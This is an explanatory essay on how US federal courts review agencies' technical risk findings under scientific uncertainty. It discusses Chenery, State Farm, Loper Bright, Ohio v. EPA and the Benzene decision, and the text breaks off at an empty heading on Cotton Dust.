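# Judicial review of agencies' technical risk findings under scientific uncertainty

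## What a court reviews when an agency says something is dangerous

Federal agencies in the United States decide whether many products and activities are dangerous enough to regulate. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits air pollution, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits exposure to chemicals at work, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls drugs and food additives. A company, a state or a citizens' group can ask a federal court to set such a decision aside, a process called judicial review. The judges examine the power the agency claimed, the evidence it had and the reasons it published, but they do not normally investigate the danger themselves. The main law on the subject, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), sets default procedures for agencies and default grounds for overturning their actions. Many safety statutes add their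 own procedures and tests.

### From statute to rule

An agency has only the power that Congress gives it by statute, and the wording varies between statutes. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must list pollutants that contribute to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". A statute on nuclear power requires that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission be notified of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard". Both provisions let officials act before anyone is hurt, but only the nuclear statute leaves the agency to define its key phrase by regulation.

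Most agencies turn such a grant into binding rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) describes. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment. The agency considers the comments and, if it goes ahead, publishes a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The final rule may differ from the proposal, but not so much that the companies it binds had no real chance to comment on it. An agency may skip the comment period only for good cause, such as when waiting for comments would be impracticable.

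The studies, comments and explanations that accumulate while an agency develops a rule form the administrative record. A court normally judges the rule on that record alone, so lawyers on both sides try to get their evidence into it before the agency decides.

To sue, a challenger needs standing, meaning a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the agency's action caused and that a court could probably remedy. The action must also be final. A company that must obey a new rule or face serious penalties can usually meet both requirements without waiting for the agency to enforce it. The people a rule would protect have a harder time, because their injury is often only a risk. Winters (2013), in *False Certainty*, compared how the federal appeals courts handle such claims. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears much of the litigation over agency rules, has wanted plaintiffs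 to quantify the added risk. The Second Circuit in New York has accepted a credible threat of harm without a number. Winters objects that requiring numbers at this stage makes plaintiffs prove their case before the court has agreed to hear it. The requirement also makes it easier to get into court with a complaint that an agency was too cautious than with one that it was not cautious enough.

The default deadline for suing over a rule is six years. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the six years start when the rule injures the challenger, so a firm founded long after a rule took effect can now challenge it, unless the statute sets a stricter deadline, as many do.

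### Why the reasons given at the time decide the case

The rule that courts judge an agency's decision only by the reasons the agency gave comes from a dispute over share trading. While the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganize a utility holding company, the company's managers bought some of its preferred stock, which one plan would have converted into more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock. The Commission found no fraud, but it required the managers to give up the shares at cost plus dividends because it believed that courts had already barred directors from such trading. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that courts had not barred it, and refused to uphold the order on any other ground. The Commission then reached the same result by relying on the holding company statute and its own experience of reorganizations, and the Supreme Court upheld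 that decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947).

The Supreme Court wrote that a court must judge an agency's decision "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency", and the agency must state those grounds clearly enough that judges need not guess at them. This burden is unusual. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts regularly uphold federal statutes for reasons Congress never gave, and that an appeals court may affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason. Government lawyers defending a risk finding, however, cannot offer a better argument for the danger than the one the agency published. If the agency loses, it can often issue the same rule again with better reasons.

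Critics can test those reasons only if they can see the studies behind them. The D.C. Circuit's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) is the classic authority for a duty to disclose. In 1971 EPA limited the dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material. It relied partly on tests at a plant in Pennsylvania, but did not release the full test methods until April 1972, four months after issuing the final rule. An engineer who examined them for a cement company calculated that a test result reported as 0.202 pounds per ton should have been about 0.404. If he was right, a plant EPA had used as evidence that kilns could meet the limit had exceeded it. The court sent the record back so that EPA could respond, but EPA added the engineer's analysis to the file without answering it.

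The D.C. Circuit then sent the standard back to EPA. It held that an agency should generally disclose the basis of a rule when it proposes the rule, and may not rely on crucial data that nobody outside the agency has seen. But EPA did not have to answer every comment, and a critic had to show why an alleged error might have changed the result. Challengers could not hold back an objection and raise it for the first time in court. EPA's lawyers had also argued that the tests were not the primary basis for the standard. That argument failed for the reason given in *Chenery*, that lawyers cannot disown the grounds their agency gave.

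Courts still block rules because an agency failed to answer a comment adequately. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal ozone plan because EPA had probably not dealt adequately with a comment about how the plan's cost assumptions would change if it did not cover some states. EPA had noticed the problem but had not explained why it made no difference. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, treated the omission as minor.

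### Four questions, and who answers them

Most challenges to a risk finding come down to four questions:

1. Did Congress authorize the action?
2. What finding does the statute demand before the agency may act?
3. Does the record support that finding?
4. Is the agency's reasoning sound?

Suppose an agency bans a solvent. The manufacturer might dispute the agency's authority by arguing that the statute covers household products and not factories. It might argue that the agency failed to make the required finding, because the law requires an "unreasonable risk" and the agency looked for any risk at all. It might challenge the evidence by arguing that the only animal study was too small to support the conclusion. Or it might object to the agency's reasoning because the agency never considered whether the likely substitute is worse. In the 1980 Benzene decision, OSHA lost because it had not made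 the finding of significant risk that the Supreme Court read OSHA's statute to require.

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was a permissible one. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The majority relied on the APA, which directs courts to decide "all relevant questions of law" and sets deferential standards only for reviewing policymaking and factfinding. Judges now decide for themselves whether Congress authorized an action and what finding the statute requires. They still defer, to a degree, on whether the record supports the finding and whether the agency's reasoning is sound. They usually review those questions under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, whose more searching form lawyers associate with the 1983 *State Farm* decision.

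The Supreme Court said that a technical ambiguity does not show that Congress meant the agency to resolve it, and that the parties can educate the judges, in response to the government's argument that agencies know their subjects better than judges do. An agency's reading may still persuade a court, especially where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Congress can also deliberately give an agency discretion by leaving it a term to define or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. On this approach, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has real latitude to define "substantial safety hazard", but EPA gets no deference on what "endanger" means.

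That leaves the cases in between, where an agency applies a statutory word to particular facts. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court recalled two decisions from the 1940s in which it had deferred to agencies on such questions, one on whether a coal-burning railroad was a coal "producer" and one on whether newsboys were "employees". It said this deference was limited to questions bound up with the facts and had never been applied consistently. Whether a given chance of cancer is "unreasonable" looks much like those questions, and the opinion does not make clear how much deference an agency's answer would get.

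### The major questions doctrine

When a court reviews whether an agency has the authority to act, it sometimes applies the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets EPA set standards for power plants that reflect the "best system of emission reduction" the agency has found to be adequately demonstrated. EPA's 2015 Clean Power Plan set emission limits that assumed electricity generation would shift from coal to cleaner sources. The Court held that Congress had not given EPA the power to base limits on such a shift.

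The majority asked for "something more than a merely plausible textual basis" in extraordinary cases (excerpted in Barnett and Blackman, *Constitutional Law*, 2022). The Court applied the doctrine again in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), where the Secretary of Education had tried to cancel about $430 billion of student loans under a power to "waive or modify" certain provisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never set a specific test for what counts as a major question, so an agency cannot know in advance whether it will face one. If Congress has not clearly granted the power, the court does not need to consider the evidence of danger, so a strong record does not help the agency.

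### Do courts keep the two kinds of review apart?

*Loper Bright* works only if judges can tell a question of law from a question of judgment. In *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, Bolinder (2026) argues that some judges already fail to do this. He was one of the fishermen's lawyers in *Loper Bright*, so he is not a neutral observer. He worries that a court that approves of an agency's reasoning will treat it as proof of the agency's legal authority, which would bring back deference under another name. He also thinks judges should review the reasoning itself more leniently than they often do.

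Bolinder's main example is *Relentless*, the companion case to *Loper Bright*, after it returned to a trial court in Rhode Island. The dispute was whether the government could make fishing boats pay for the monitors they carry. In July 2025 the court ruled for the government again. It held that a statutory phrase allowing "necessary and appropriate" measures gave the fisheries agency wide discretion, and it pointed to earlier rulings that the rule reflected reasoned decisionmaking. Bolinder thinks the court skipped the step of working out what the phrase permits. He has a point that the court did little fresh analysis, but it had some basis for starting where it did, because the Supreme Court had listed "appropriate" among the words that give agencies flexibility.

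He prefers the Eighth Circuit's handling of *Zimmer Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025), a challenge to limits on media ownership. The judges found that Congress had left it to the Commission to decide how much competition to consider, and they did not second-guess its market definitions. But they gave the Commission no deference on the meaning of "modify", which they interpreted using dictionaries and statutory context, and they ruled against it on that question.

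Legal interpretation is harder to separate from technical judgment when the statutory word is one of degree. Bolinder imagines a law that lets EPA require a "reasonable number" of cleaning devices on a smokestack, in an industry where five to ten is normal. A demand for a million devices would plainly break the law. If EPA demands twenty, he says, the judge must first decide by textual analysis how far "reasonable" stretches, and only then defer. But textual analysis probably can't settle that, because a judge would want to know what the extra devices achieve and what they cost, and that is the evidence on which the agency is supposed to get deference. Safety statutes often use such words, so the same problem will arise whenever a court has to decide how much risk is "significant" or "unreasonable".

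### Three kinds of uncertainty

Scientific uncertainty in these cases sometimes means that data are missing. Winters gives the example of cancer, which may appear decades after the exposure that caused it. By then researchers struggle to establish how much of a chemical a worker breathed in, or to separate its effect from other influences in the worker's life. Better records or longer studies would narrow the gap, so a challenger can reasonably ask why the agency did not use data it could have obtained.

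In other cases, the agency has data, but experts disagree about which model to use to interpret them. Laboratories test chemicals on animals at high doses, while people are usually exposed to low ones, so the agency has to choose a method for estimating the low-dose effect from the high-dose results. Because federal agencies have used different methods, two of them can publish different risk estimates for the same substance. A court will want to know why the agency chose its method.

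There are also questions that can be asked in scientific terms but that science cannot answer, which the physicist Alvin Weinberg called "trans-science" in 1972. One is the exact dose at which a chemical poses some very low level of risk. If a dose causes one extra cancer per million animals, a study of a few hundred will almost certainly miss it. Even a study of a million would be expected to find only one extra case, which researchers could not distinguish from the tumors that occur anyway. An agency that must pick a number here is making a policy choice, even if the number appears in a technical document, and no research it could feasibly do will change that. If a court requires proof in such a case, the agency can never regulate. Whether the court may require proof depends on what finding the statute calls for.

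## Arbitrary-and-capricious review and substantial evidence

Under the APA, a court must overturn an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or unlawful in some other way. Courts apply this test to notice-and-comment rules unless another statute supplies a different one. The Supreme Court now summarizes the test as a requirement that agency action be "reasonable and reasonably explained", so a court can set aside a sensible rule if the agency explained it badly.

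A separate clause of the APA requires courts to set aside findings that lack substantial evidence. It covers only formal proceedings, in which the agency holds a trial-like hearing and decides on the evidence presented there. Since 1938, the Supreme Court has defined substantial evidence as such "relevant evidence as a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion". Courts also compare the agency to a jury, and treat the evidence as substantial if a trial judge would have to let a jury decide the point. The evidence need not persuade the reviewing judges.

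The arbitrary-and-capricious test covers an agency's whole decision, including its choice among alternatives, while the substantial evidence test covers only findings of fact. Several safety statutes nevertheless require "substantial evidence" in ordinary rulemaking, and courts disagree about whether that makes a danger harder to prove.

### The repeal of the passive-restraint rule

The leading case on arbitrary-and-capricious review began when an agency dropped a safety rule. In 1967 the Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. The department therefore turned to passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the department, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries a year. The department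 ordered manufacturers to phase in either airbags or automatic belts attached to the door, starting with large cars in model year 1982.

NHTSA repealed the requirement in 1981, under a new administration and with the car industry in financial difficulty. It still thought the technology worked, but the manufacturers' plans had changed. In 1977 the agency had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but by 1981 the manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. Owners could easily detach most of those belts and leave them off. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even 5 percentage points, and it did not think such an uncertain benefit justified a cost of about $1 billion. The insurer State Farm and a trade association of insurers sued.

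The Supreme Court ruled against the agency. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) first rejected two arguments for a more lenient test. The manufacturers wanted judges to review a repeal like a decision never to regulate, but White answered that a repeal reverses the agency's own earlier judgment about how to carry out the statute. The department suggested that its action needed only the minimal rationality that the Constitution requires of a statute, but White replied that agency actions do not get the same presumption of validity as acts of Congress.

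He then listed four grounds on which a court would normally find a rule arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it.
- Its conclusion is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

White added that judges may not substitute their judgment for the agency's and should uphold an unclear decision if they can reasonably make out how the agency reached it.

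All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. If detachable belts did not protect people, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which the agency still described as effective. Its rulemaking statement did not mention that option. In court, the agency's defenders raised difficulties with small cars and public opinion, but under *Chenery* the agency had to give those reasons when it made its decision. White did not require agencies to consider every conceivable alternative, but airbags were already one of the two technologies that the existing rule accepted.

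The justices split five to four over the automatic belts. NHTSA had data from cars already sold with them. In Volkswagen Rabbits, belt use was 84 percent with automatic belts and 34 percent with manual ones. In 1978 and 1979 Chevettes, it was 72 and 34 percent. The agency discounted these results because an interlock stopped the cars from starting unless the belt was fastened, and because the buyers were not typical. The interlock cannot be the whole explanation, since Chevettes sold in 1980 had none and still showed 70 percent use. But the majority deferred to NHTSA, because how far a field study generalizes is the kind of question judges should leave to an agency.

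Without those studies, nobody had reliable evidence of what drivers would do. The agency's defenders argued that "substantial uncertainty" about a rule's benefits justified repealing it. White agreed that an agency may revoke a rule because of serious uncertainty, even without direct evidence for its conclusion. But the agency cannot merely recite the phrase "substantial uncertainty". It must explain the evidence it has and connect that evidence to its choice, and it should generally explain why it acted before looking for more.

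NHTSA's explanation failed because the agency overlooked a difference between manual and automatic belts. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt, once reattached, protects the user until he or she detaches it again. The agency's own surveys had found that most people who went without belts forgot them or found them a nuisance, and that many motorists wore them some of the time. So the inertia that kept manual belt use low might well keep automatic belt use high. NHTSA could still conclude that use would hardly rise, but only after addressing this difference.

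Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this issue, thought the agency had explained itself adequately by saying that it expected a small increase in seatbelt use and did not think the increase worth the cost. He also said the change seemed related to the election of a new President, which he called a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing costs and benefits. Under the majority's approach, a new administration can still change policy, but it must give reasons that the record supports. The ruling did not itself require airbags, but in 1984 the department issued a new rule requiring passive restraints unless states with two thirds of the population passed seatbelt laws.

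Justice White said that the standard of review is the same whether an agency tightens regulation or loosens it. An agency that restricts a product therefore cannot justify the restriction just by saying that nobody knows whether the product is safe. It must explain why, under its statute, the gaps in the evidence support a restriction now rather than further study or a warning label.

### How far judges should go into the science

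Lawyers call the searching review in *State Farm* "hard look" review. The phrase comes from Judge Harold Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit, who wrote in a 1970 broadcasting case that courts should check whether an agency had taken a hard look at the main problems. The phrase now also describes the judges' own scrutiny. During the 1970s, Leventhal and his colleague David Bazelon disagreed about how judges should scrutinize technical subjects.

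In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), carmakers asked EPA for one more year to meet the 1975 emission limits. EPA refused, using test data and a statistical method to predict that they could comply in time. Judge Leventhal, writing for the court, examined the method in detail. The court found that EPA had not shown it to be reliable and sent the case back. Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but wrote that he did not know enough about the engineering to say whether the statistics were valid. He wanted judges to insist on procedures, such as cross-examination, that would expose the agency's reasoning to people with the expertise to judge it. Leventhal replied in a 1976 case on leaded gasoline that Congress had told courts to review these decisions, and that judges had to learn the technical background needed to do so.

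Under Bazelon's approach, an agency can hold every hearing its critics ask for and still reason badly, while under Leventhal's, a judge who studies the science may misunderstand it and blame the agency for the confusion. The Supreme Court largely ruled out Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), which reversed one of his opinions on nuclear power and held that courts may not add procedures that the law does not require. The defenders of the seatbelt repeal invoked that decision in *State Farm*, and White answered that the Court was not dictating any procedure. A judge who distrusts a technical decision now usually has to find fault with the agency's reasons, which pushes courts toward Leventhal's approach. But in *Baltimore Gas*, decided earlier in the same month as *State Farm*, the Court had said that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

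In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule (2016) call for much lighter review, arguing that agencies often have good reason to make decisions that look inaccurate or even arbitrary. Time, information and staff are scarce, so the right question is rarely what would be rational under ideal conditions. Suppose the evidence supports an exposure limit anywhere between 5 and 10 units, and narrowing the range would take ten years. An agency cannot prove that 7 is better than 8, but choosing 7 may be wiser than waiting. Under a thin rationality test, courts would ask whether the agency acted on reasons but, according to Ballotpedia's page on the article, not whether those reasons were scientifically valid.

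That argument is strongest where more research would not be worthwhile. It is weaker where an agency ignored something it already knew. NHTSA would probably have lost on airbags even under a thin test, because it gave no reason for passing over them. It might have won on detachable belts, where it gave a reason but the majority found a gap in it. The Supreme Court has not adopted the thin test, so an agency writing a rule today has to prepare for review under *State Farm*.

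### Whether "substantial evidence" demands more

Congress attached the substantial evidence test to OSHA's health and safety standards in 1970 as part of a compromise. The House wanted formal hearings and the stricter-sounding test that went with them, while the Senate wanted ordinary rulemaking. The final law combined the Senate's procedure with the House's test. Congress put similar wording into statutes on coal mines, flammable fabrics and consumer products.

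The best-known argument that the difference in wording between the two tests doesn't matter comes from *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (1984), known as *ADAPSO*. The Federal Reserve had allowed Citicorp to sell data processing services and had amended its rules to let other bank holding companies do the same. A trade association of data processing firms challenged both decisions under a statute that specified the substantial evidence test. Antonin Scalia, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, held that this test and the arbitrary-and-capricious test require the same amount of factual support.

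Scalia reasoned that the arbitrary-and-capricious clause is a catchall that covers decisions without adequate factual support. A factual judgment that rests on insubstantial evidence is arbitrary, so the arbitrary-and-capricious and substantial-evidence tests require the same degree of factual support. They differ in where the evidence must be. In a formal proceeding, it must be in the closed record of the hearing. In an informal one, the agency may also use other material it had when it decided, although *Portland Cement* requires it to disclose the most critical data behind a rule. Scalia added that a stricter test for formal proceedings would oddly require the Federal Reserve to have more proof to approve one company's services than to approve the same services for every bank holding company in the country.

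Scalia was more cautious about the safety statutes, accepting that Congress might have meant some of them to require closer review because the substantial evidence test had a reputation for being tougher. But he saw little appeal in a standard somewhere between enough evidence for a jury and a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. He also asked whether a court should follow what Congress wanted or what it wrote if Congress chose the words "substantial evidence" because it mistakenly believed they set a stricter test. He did not need to answer that question to decide the case under the banking statute.

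The Fifth Circuit had already held in *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1978), a case about swimming pool slides, that Congress wanted courts to examine the Commission's rules more closely than the arbitrary-and-capricious test would allow. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991), it applied the words "substantial evidence" in a similarly demanding way to EPA's asbestos ban. Whether a record was sufficient could therefore depend on which appeals court reviewed it.

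More recent authority favors Scalia's view. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a former construction worker sought disability benefits. An expert testified that the economy had 240,000 jobs for bench assemblers and 120,000 for sorters, work he could supposedly still do. She based the figures partly on her own surveys, which she refused to hand over because they were in her clients' files. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that her refusal did not automatically disqualify the testimony. Justice Kagan wrote that the threshold for substantial evidence "is not high". The evidence must be "more than a mere scintilla" but need only meet the 1938 reasonable-mind definition.

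An agency should be careful about relying on *Biestek* to defend a safety rule. The case concerned an informal hearing on one man's benefits, and the Court decided only that there was no blanket rule against expert testimony based on undisclosed surveys. An agency that based a national standard on such surveys would also have to overcome *Portland Cement*. But Kagan called substantial evidence a term of art used throughout administrative law, which makes it harder to argue that the phrase sets a stricter standard in a safety statute. Scalia seems right that the phrase does not raise the amount of proof required. It may still affect results, because a judge who believes Congress asked for closer review is likely to find more faults in a rule.

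### Explaining a change of position

*State Farm* left some doubt about whether an agency that changes its policy must meet a higher standard than one setting policy for the first time. The Supreme Court took up that question in a dispute over swearing on television. Until 2004, the Federal Communications Commission had not treated an isolated expletive used for emphasis as indecent. It changed that policy and then found that Fox had broken the indecency rules with two live awards shows. An appeals court held that the Commission had not adequately justified the change.

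In *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (Scalia, 2009), the Supreme Court reversed that decision. An agency must normally show that it knows it is changing position. The new policy must be lawful, there must be good reasons for it, and the agency must believe it is better. The agency does not have to convince a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones, but it may have to explain more if its earlier policy rested on factual findings or if people had relied on it.

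*Fox* also helps agencies that lack data. The Commission had no study showing that isolated expletives harm children, and Scalia did not require one. He thought it was enough to know that children copy what they hear. He also deferred to the Commission's prediction that broadcasters would air more expletives if it exempted isolated ones. An agency can cite *Fox* to argue that common sense may substitute for missing evidence, but the argument will be weaker where the danger is unfamiliar and experts dispute how it would arise.

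The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine when e-cigarette makers complained that the FDA had changed its requirements between issuing guidance and rejecting their applications. Under the test, as the law firm Carlton Fields summarizes it in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a court first decides whether the agency changed course and, if so, whether it gave a satisfactory reason. In April 2025 the justices unanimously held that the Fifth Circuit was wrong to set aside the rejections as arbitrary.

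### The comment in *Ohio v. EPA*

The Supreme Court was stricter about explanation in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The case concerned EPA's ozone plan for 23 states whose pollution drifts across their borders. EPA compared the cost of various controls with how much they would improve air quality downwind, and looked for the point at which further spending would achieve very little. It called this point the "knee in the curve" and used it to choose the same package of controls for every state.

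EPA could impose its plan only on states whose own plans it had validly rejected or that had submitted none. Other courts suspended many of the rejections, and eventually the plan no longer applied to 12 of the 23 states, which accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions EPA had meant to address. A clause kept the plan in force for the remaining states, but EPA had not explained why the same controls would still be cost-effective there. Five justices therefore concluded that the challengers were likely to show that EPA had ignored an important aspect of the problem, and they suspended the plan for those challengers while the case continued.

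Justice Barrett pointed out in dissent that the majority had not found the plan itself unreasonable. She thought EPA had set its limits from nationwide data on each industry, so the number of states covered did not affect them. EPA had said so in April 2024, but the majority could not consider an explanation issued after the rule. Barrett also doubted that anyone had raised the objection in time. The closest comment was a single sentence in a passage criticizing EPA for proposing its own plan before it finished ruling on the states' plans. Barrett's reading is more natural because, although the sentence said EPA would need a new assessment if it changed its mind about those plans, it mentioned neither cost-effectiveness nor states leaving a finished plan.

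In *Every Court Everywhere All at Once*, Lienke (2025) warns that challengers could use the decision to demand an analysis of every way in which a lawsuit might cut a rule down. A rule with ten provisions has more than a thousand possible combinations of provisions. He proposes a narrower reading, under which an agency that receives a comment raising this issue may not simply assert that the rest of the rule would survive. The agency could justify that assertion, concede that some provisions depend on others, or write fallback limits in advance. It could also explain why it was deferring the question until challengers took any of the provisions to court. The majority gave this reading some support when it noted that EPA did not have to address every possible combination of states.

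## The Benzene decision and the meaning of significant risk

In the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's workplace limit on benzene because the agency had not made a required finding, not because of a gap in its explanation. The companies challenging the limit did not dispute that benzene causes cancer, but they questioned whether it was dangerous at the low levels OSHA already allowed.

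### The limit and the evidence behind it

Benzene is a liquid that evaporates easily, and manufacturers use it in motor fuels, solvents, detergents and pesticides. In 1971 OSHA adopted an existing consensus limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air, averaged over eight hours. Researchers then linked benzene to leukemia, but mostly in people with far higher exposures, such as Turkish shoemakers who had worked in air containing 150 to 650 ppm. In February 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm.

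OSHA chose the 1 ppm limit under its general policy on carcinogens. Unless someone demonstrated a safe level, the agency assumed there was none and set the limit at the lowest level feasible for the affected industries. When it proposed the benzene rule, it asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous. A witness from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), OSHA's research arm, testified that once benzene was known to cause leukemia, the level of exposure "really is almost moot".

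The record contained little evidence about benzene exposures below 10 ppm. NIOSH had studied 748 workers at two Ohio plants and found seven leukemia deaths, where it would have expected 1.4. It first reported that exposures there had generally been between zero and 15 ppm. But a state survey from 1948 had found well over 100 ppm at one of the plants, and up to 1,000 ppm in places. OSHA conceded that it could not tie the extra deaths to any particular exposure level.

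A study by Dow Chemical came closer, finding three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2. The three men had apparently never encountered more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. However, they had probably worked with other suspected carcinogens, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers with much higher benzene exposures. OSHA said only that the study was consistent with the rest of the evidence. OSHA also had reports of slight blood changes and chromosome damage at low exposures, but could not say how much illness these would lead to.

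An industry witness estimated that the new limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the figure, partly because the exposure data were poor. The witness himself had called them "a lousy set of data". But OSHA also said that it had to choose the most protective feasible limit in any event, and that statement badly hurt its case in court.

OSHA estimated that employers would spend about $266 million on equipment, up to $205 million on first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene as a result. The cost per worker ranged from $1,390 in rubber manufacturing to $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene. Those figures somewhat overstate the difference, because new ventilation equipment also protects people hired later.

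The rule also banned skin contact with liquids containing more than 0.5 percent benzene, a threshold that would fall to 0.1 percent after three years. Tire makers objected that some of their workers could not do the job in gloves. Studies disagreed about whether benzene passes through skin. An expert testified that a simple test could settle the question, but OSHA did not run it.

### The plurality's argument

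Five justices voted against the standard, but they did not agree on the reasons. Justice Stevens wrote the leading opinion, a plurality opinion, meaning that it had more support than any other on the winning side but not a majority of the Court. His argument went as follows:

1. The Occupational Safety and Health Act defines a standard as a requirement "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment".
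2. A new requirement cannot be necessary for that purpose unless the workplace is currently unsafe.
3. "Safe" does not mean free of risk. Few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk.
4. A workplace is therefore unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm.
5. The definition applies to every permanent standard, including those for toxic substances.
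6. Whoever proposes a rule normally has to justify it. Congress had put the burden on manufacturers to show that pesticides were safe, but it had not done the same for chemicals at work.

OSHA had to show, with substantial evidence, that long-term exposure to 10 ppm "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. Under its carcinogen policy, it had instead required industry to prove that a safe level existed. The skin-contact ban failed for the same reason. OSHA had assumed that small doses of benzene cause cancer and that enough benzene gets through the skin to pose a cancer risk.

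The fifth premise was the most contested, because a separate provision deals specifically with toxic substances. It tells OSHA to choose the standard that best protects every worker from material harm to health "to the extent feasible". The government read this as requiring OSHA to remove every risk that industry could afford to remove. Stevens replied that scientists had identified thousands of known or suspected carcinogens in workplaces, so the government's reading would give OSHA "unprecedented power over American industry". He would not assume that Congress had granted such power without a clear mandate, and he added that a grant that broad might be an unconstitutional transfer of legislative power.

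He also pointed out that OSHA had not followed its own theory. It did not require medical examinations for workers exposed to less than 0.5 ppm, even though its policy implied that they too were at risk.

### What Stevens meant by "significant"

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water "clearly could not be considered significant". But if regularly inhaling gasoline vapors containing 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. He said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and left it to OSHA to decide, in the first instance, which risks were significant.

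The first example is a risk per drink, while the second is a risk from repeated exposure. Someone who drank five glasses a day for 70 years would have about 128,000 drinks, which at one in a billion each would add up to a lifetime risk of roughly one in 8,000. An agency therefore has to say whether its own figure covers one exposure, one year or a whole working life before it can compare that figure with either example.

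Stevens conceded that OSHA did not have to calculate the exact probability of harm or support its finding with anything near scientific certainty. The agency could use conservative assumptions, at the risk of overprotecting workers, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. He accepted that deciding how much risk is acceptable is largely a policy choice, although the agency needs evidence of how large the risk is. OSHA could also require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the limit, then use the results to check whether it had set the limit too high.

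With those concessions, OSHA might have won on the record it already had. The industry witness's estimate of two deaths every six years comes to 15 deaths among 30,000 workers over a 45-year career, or one in 2,000, which is half the risk in Stevens's gasoline example. OSHA could have argued that even the industry's figure was significant, and Stevens listed this as one possible reading of what the agency had said. But OSHA had not clearly found that it was, and under *Chenery* the Court could not make that finding for the agency.

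### The other opinions

Justice Powell joined most of the plurality opinion, but not the part containing the burden of proof, the two illustrations and the concessions. Only three justices signed that part. Powell thought OSHA had at least tried to show a significant risk, because it had found the hazards serious enough to justify hundreds of millions of dollars in spending. He thought the adequacy of the evidence was a close question, but agreed that the evidence was inadequate.

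He would not have required a number in every case. If substantial evidence showed that the available methods were too imprecise to give a reasonable estimate, OSHA could rely on the weight of expert opinion. He would also have required the costs of a standard to bear a reasonable relationship to its benefits.

Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote on constitutional grounds. He thought Congress had avoided the central choice of whether to weigh lives against costs or to protect workers up to the point of serious economic disruption. He called the words "to the extent feasible" a "legislative mirage" that members of Congress could each interpret as they liked. He would have struck down the toxic-substances provision wherever OSHA could not identify a safe level or could not feasibly require one.

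Justice Marshall, dissenting with three others, argued that the significant-risk requirement had no basis in the statute and that a general definition should not override a specific instruction about toxic substances. The history of the bill supports him. Senators complained that an early version would demand a risk-free world, although it already contained the definition Stevens relied on. Their complaint suggests that they did not understand the definition to exclude small risks. Rehnquist made a similar point, so five of the nine justices doubted the interpretation that later became law.

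Marshall objected on practical grounds that the requirement would leave agencies unable to act where data were missing. Because leukemia could take more than 20 years to appear and few employers had kept good exposure records, nobody could obtain direct evidence about the effects of 1 to 10 ppm in the foreseeable future. If OSHA had to produce a number, it would either do nothing or "deceive the public" with a calculation based on arbitrary assumptions. In Marshall's view, the workers Congress had passed the law to protect would bear the risk created by the uncertainty.

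Stevens answered that OSHA had not shown that an estimate was impossible, and had dismissed the attempt partly because it thought only absolute safety was acceptable. That is a fair criticism of the benzene rule, but it does not help an agency that tries to estimate a risk and cannot. Marshall took some comfort that the dissenters and Powell together made five justices who would let OSHA regulate a risk it could not quantify.

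### Cotton Dust and the standards that followed

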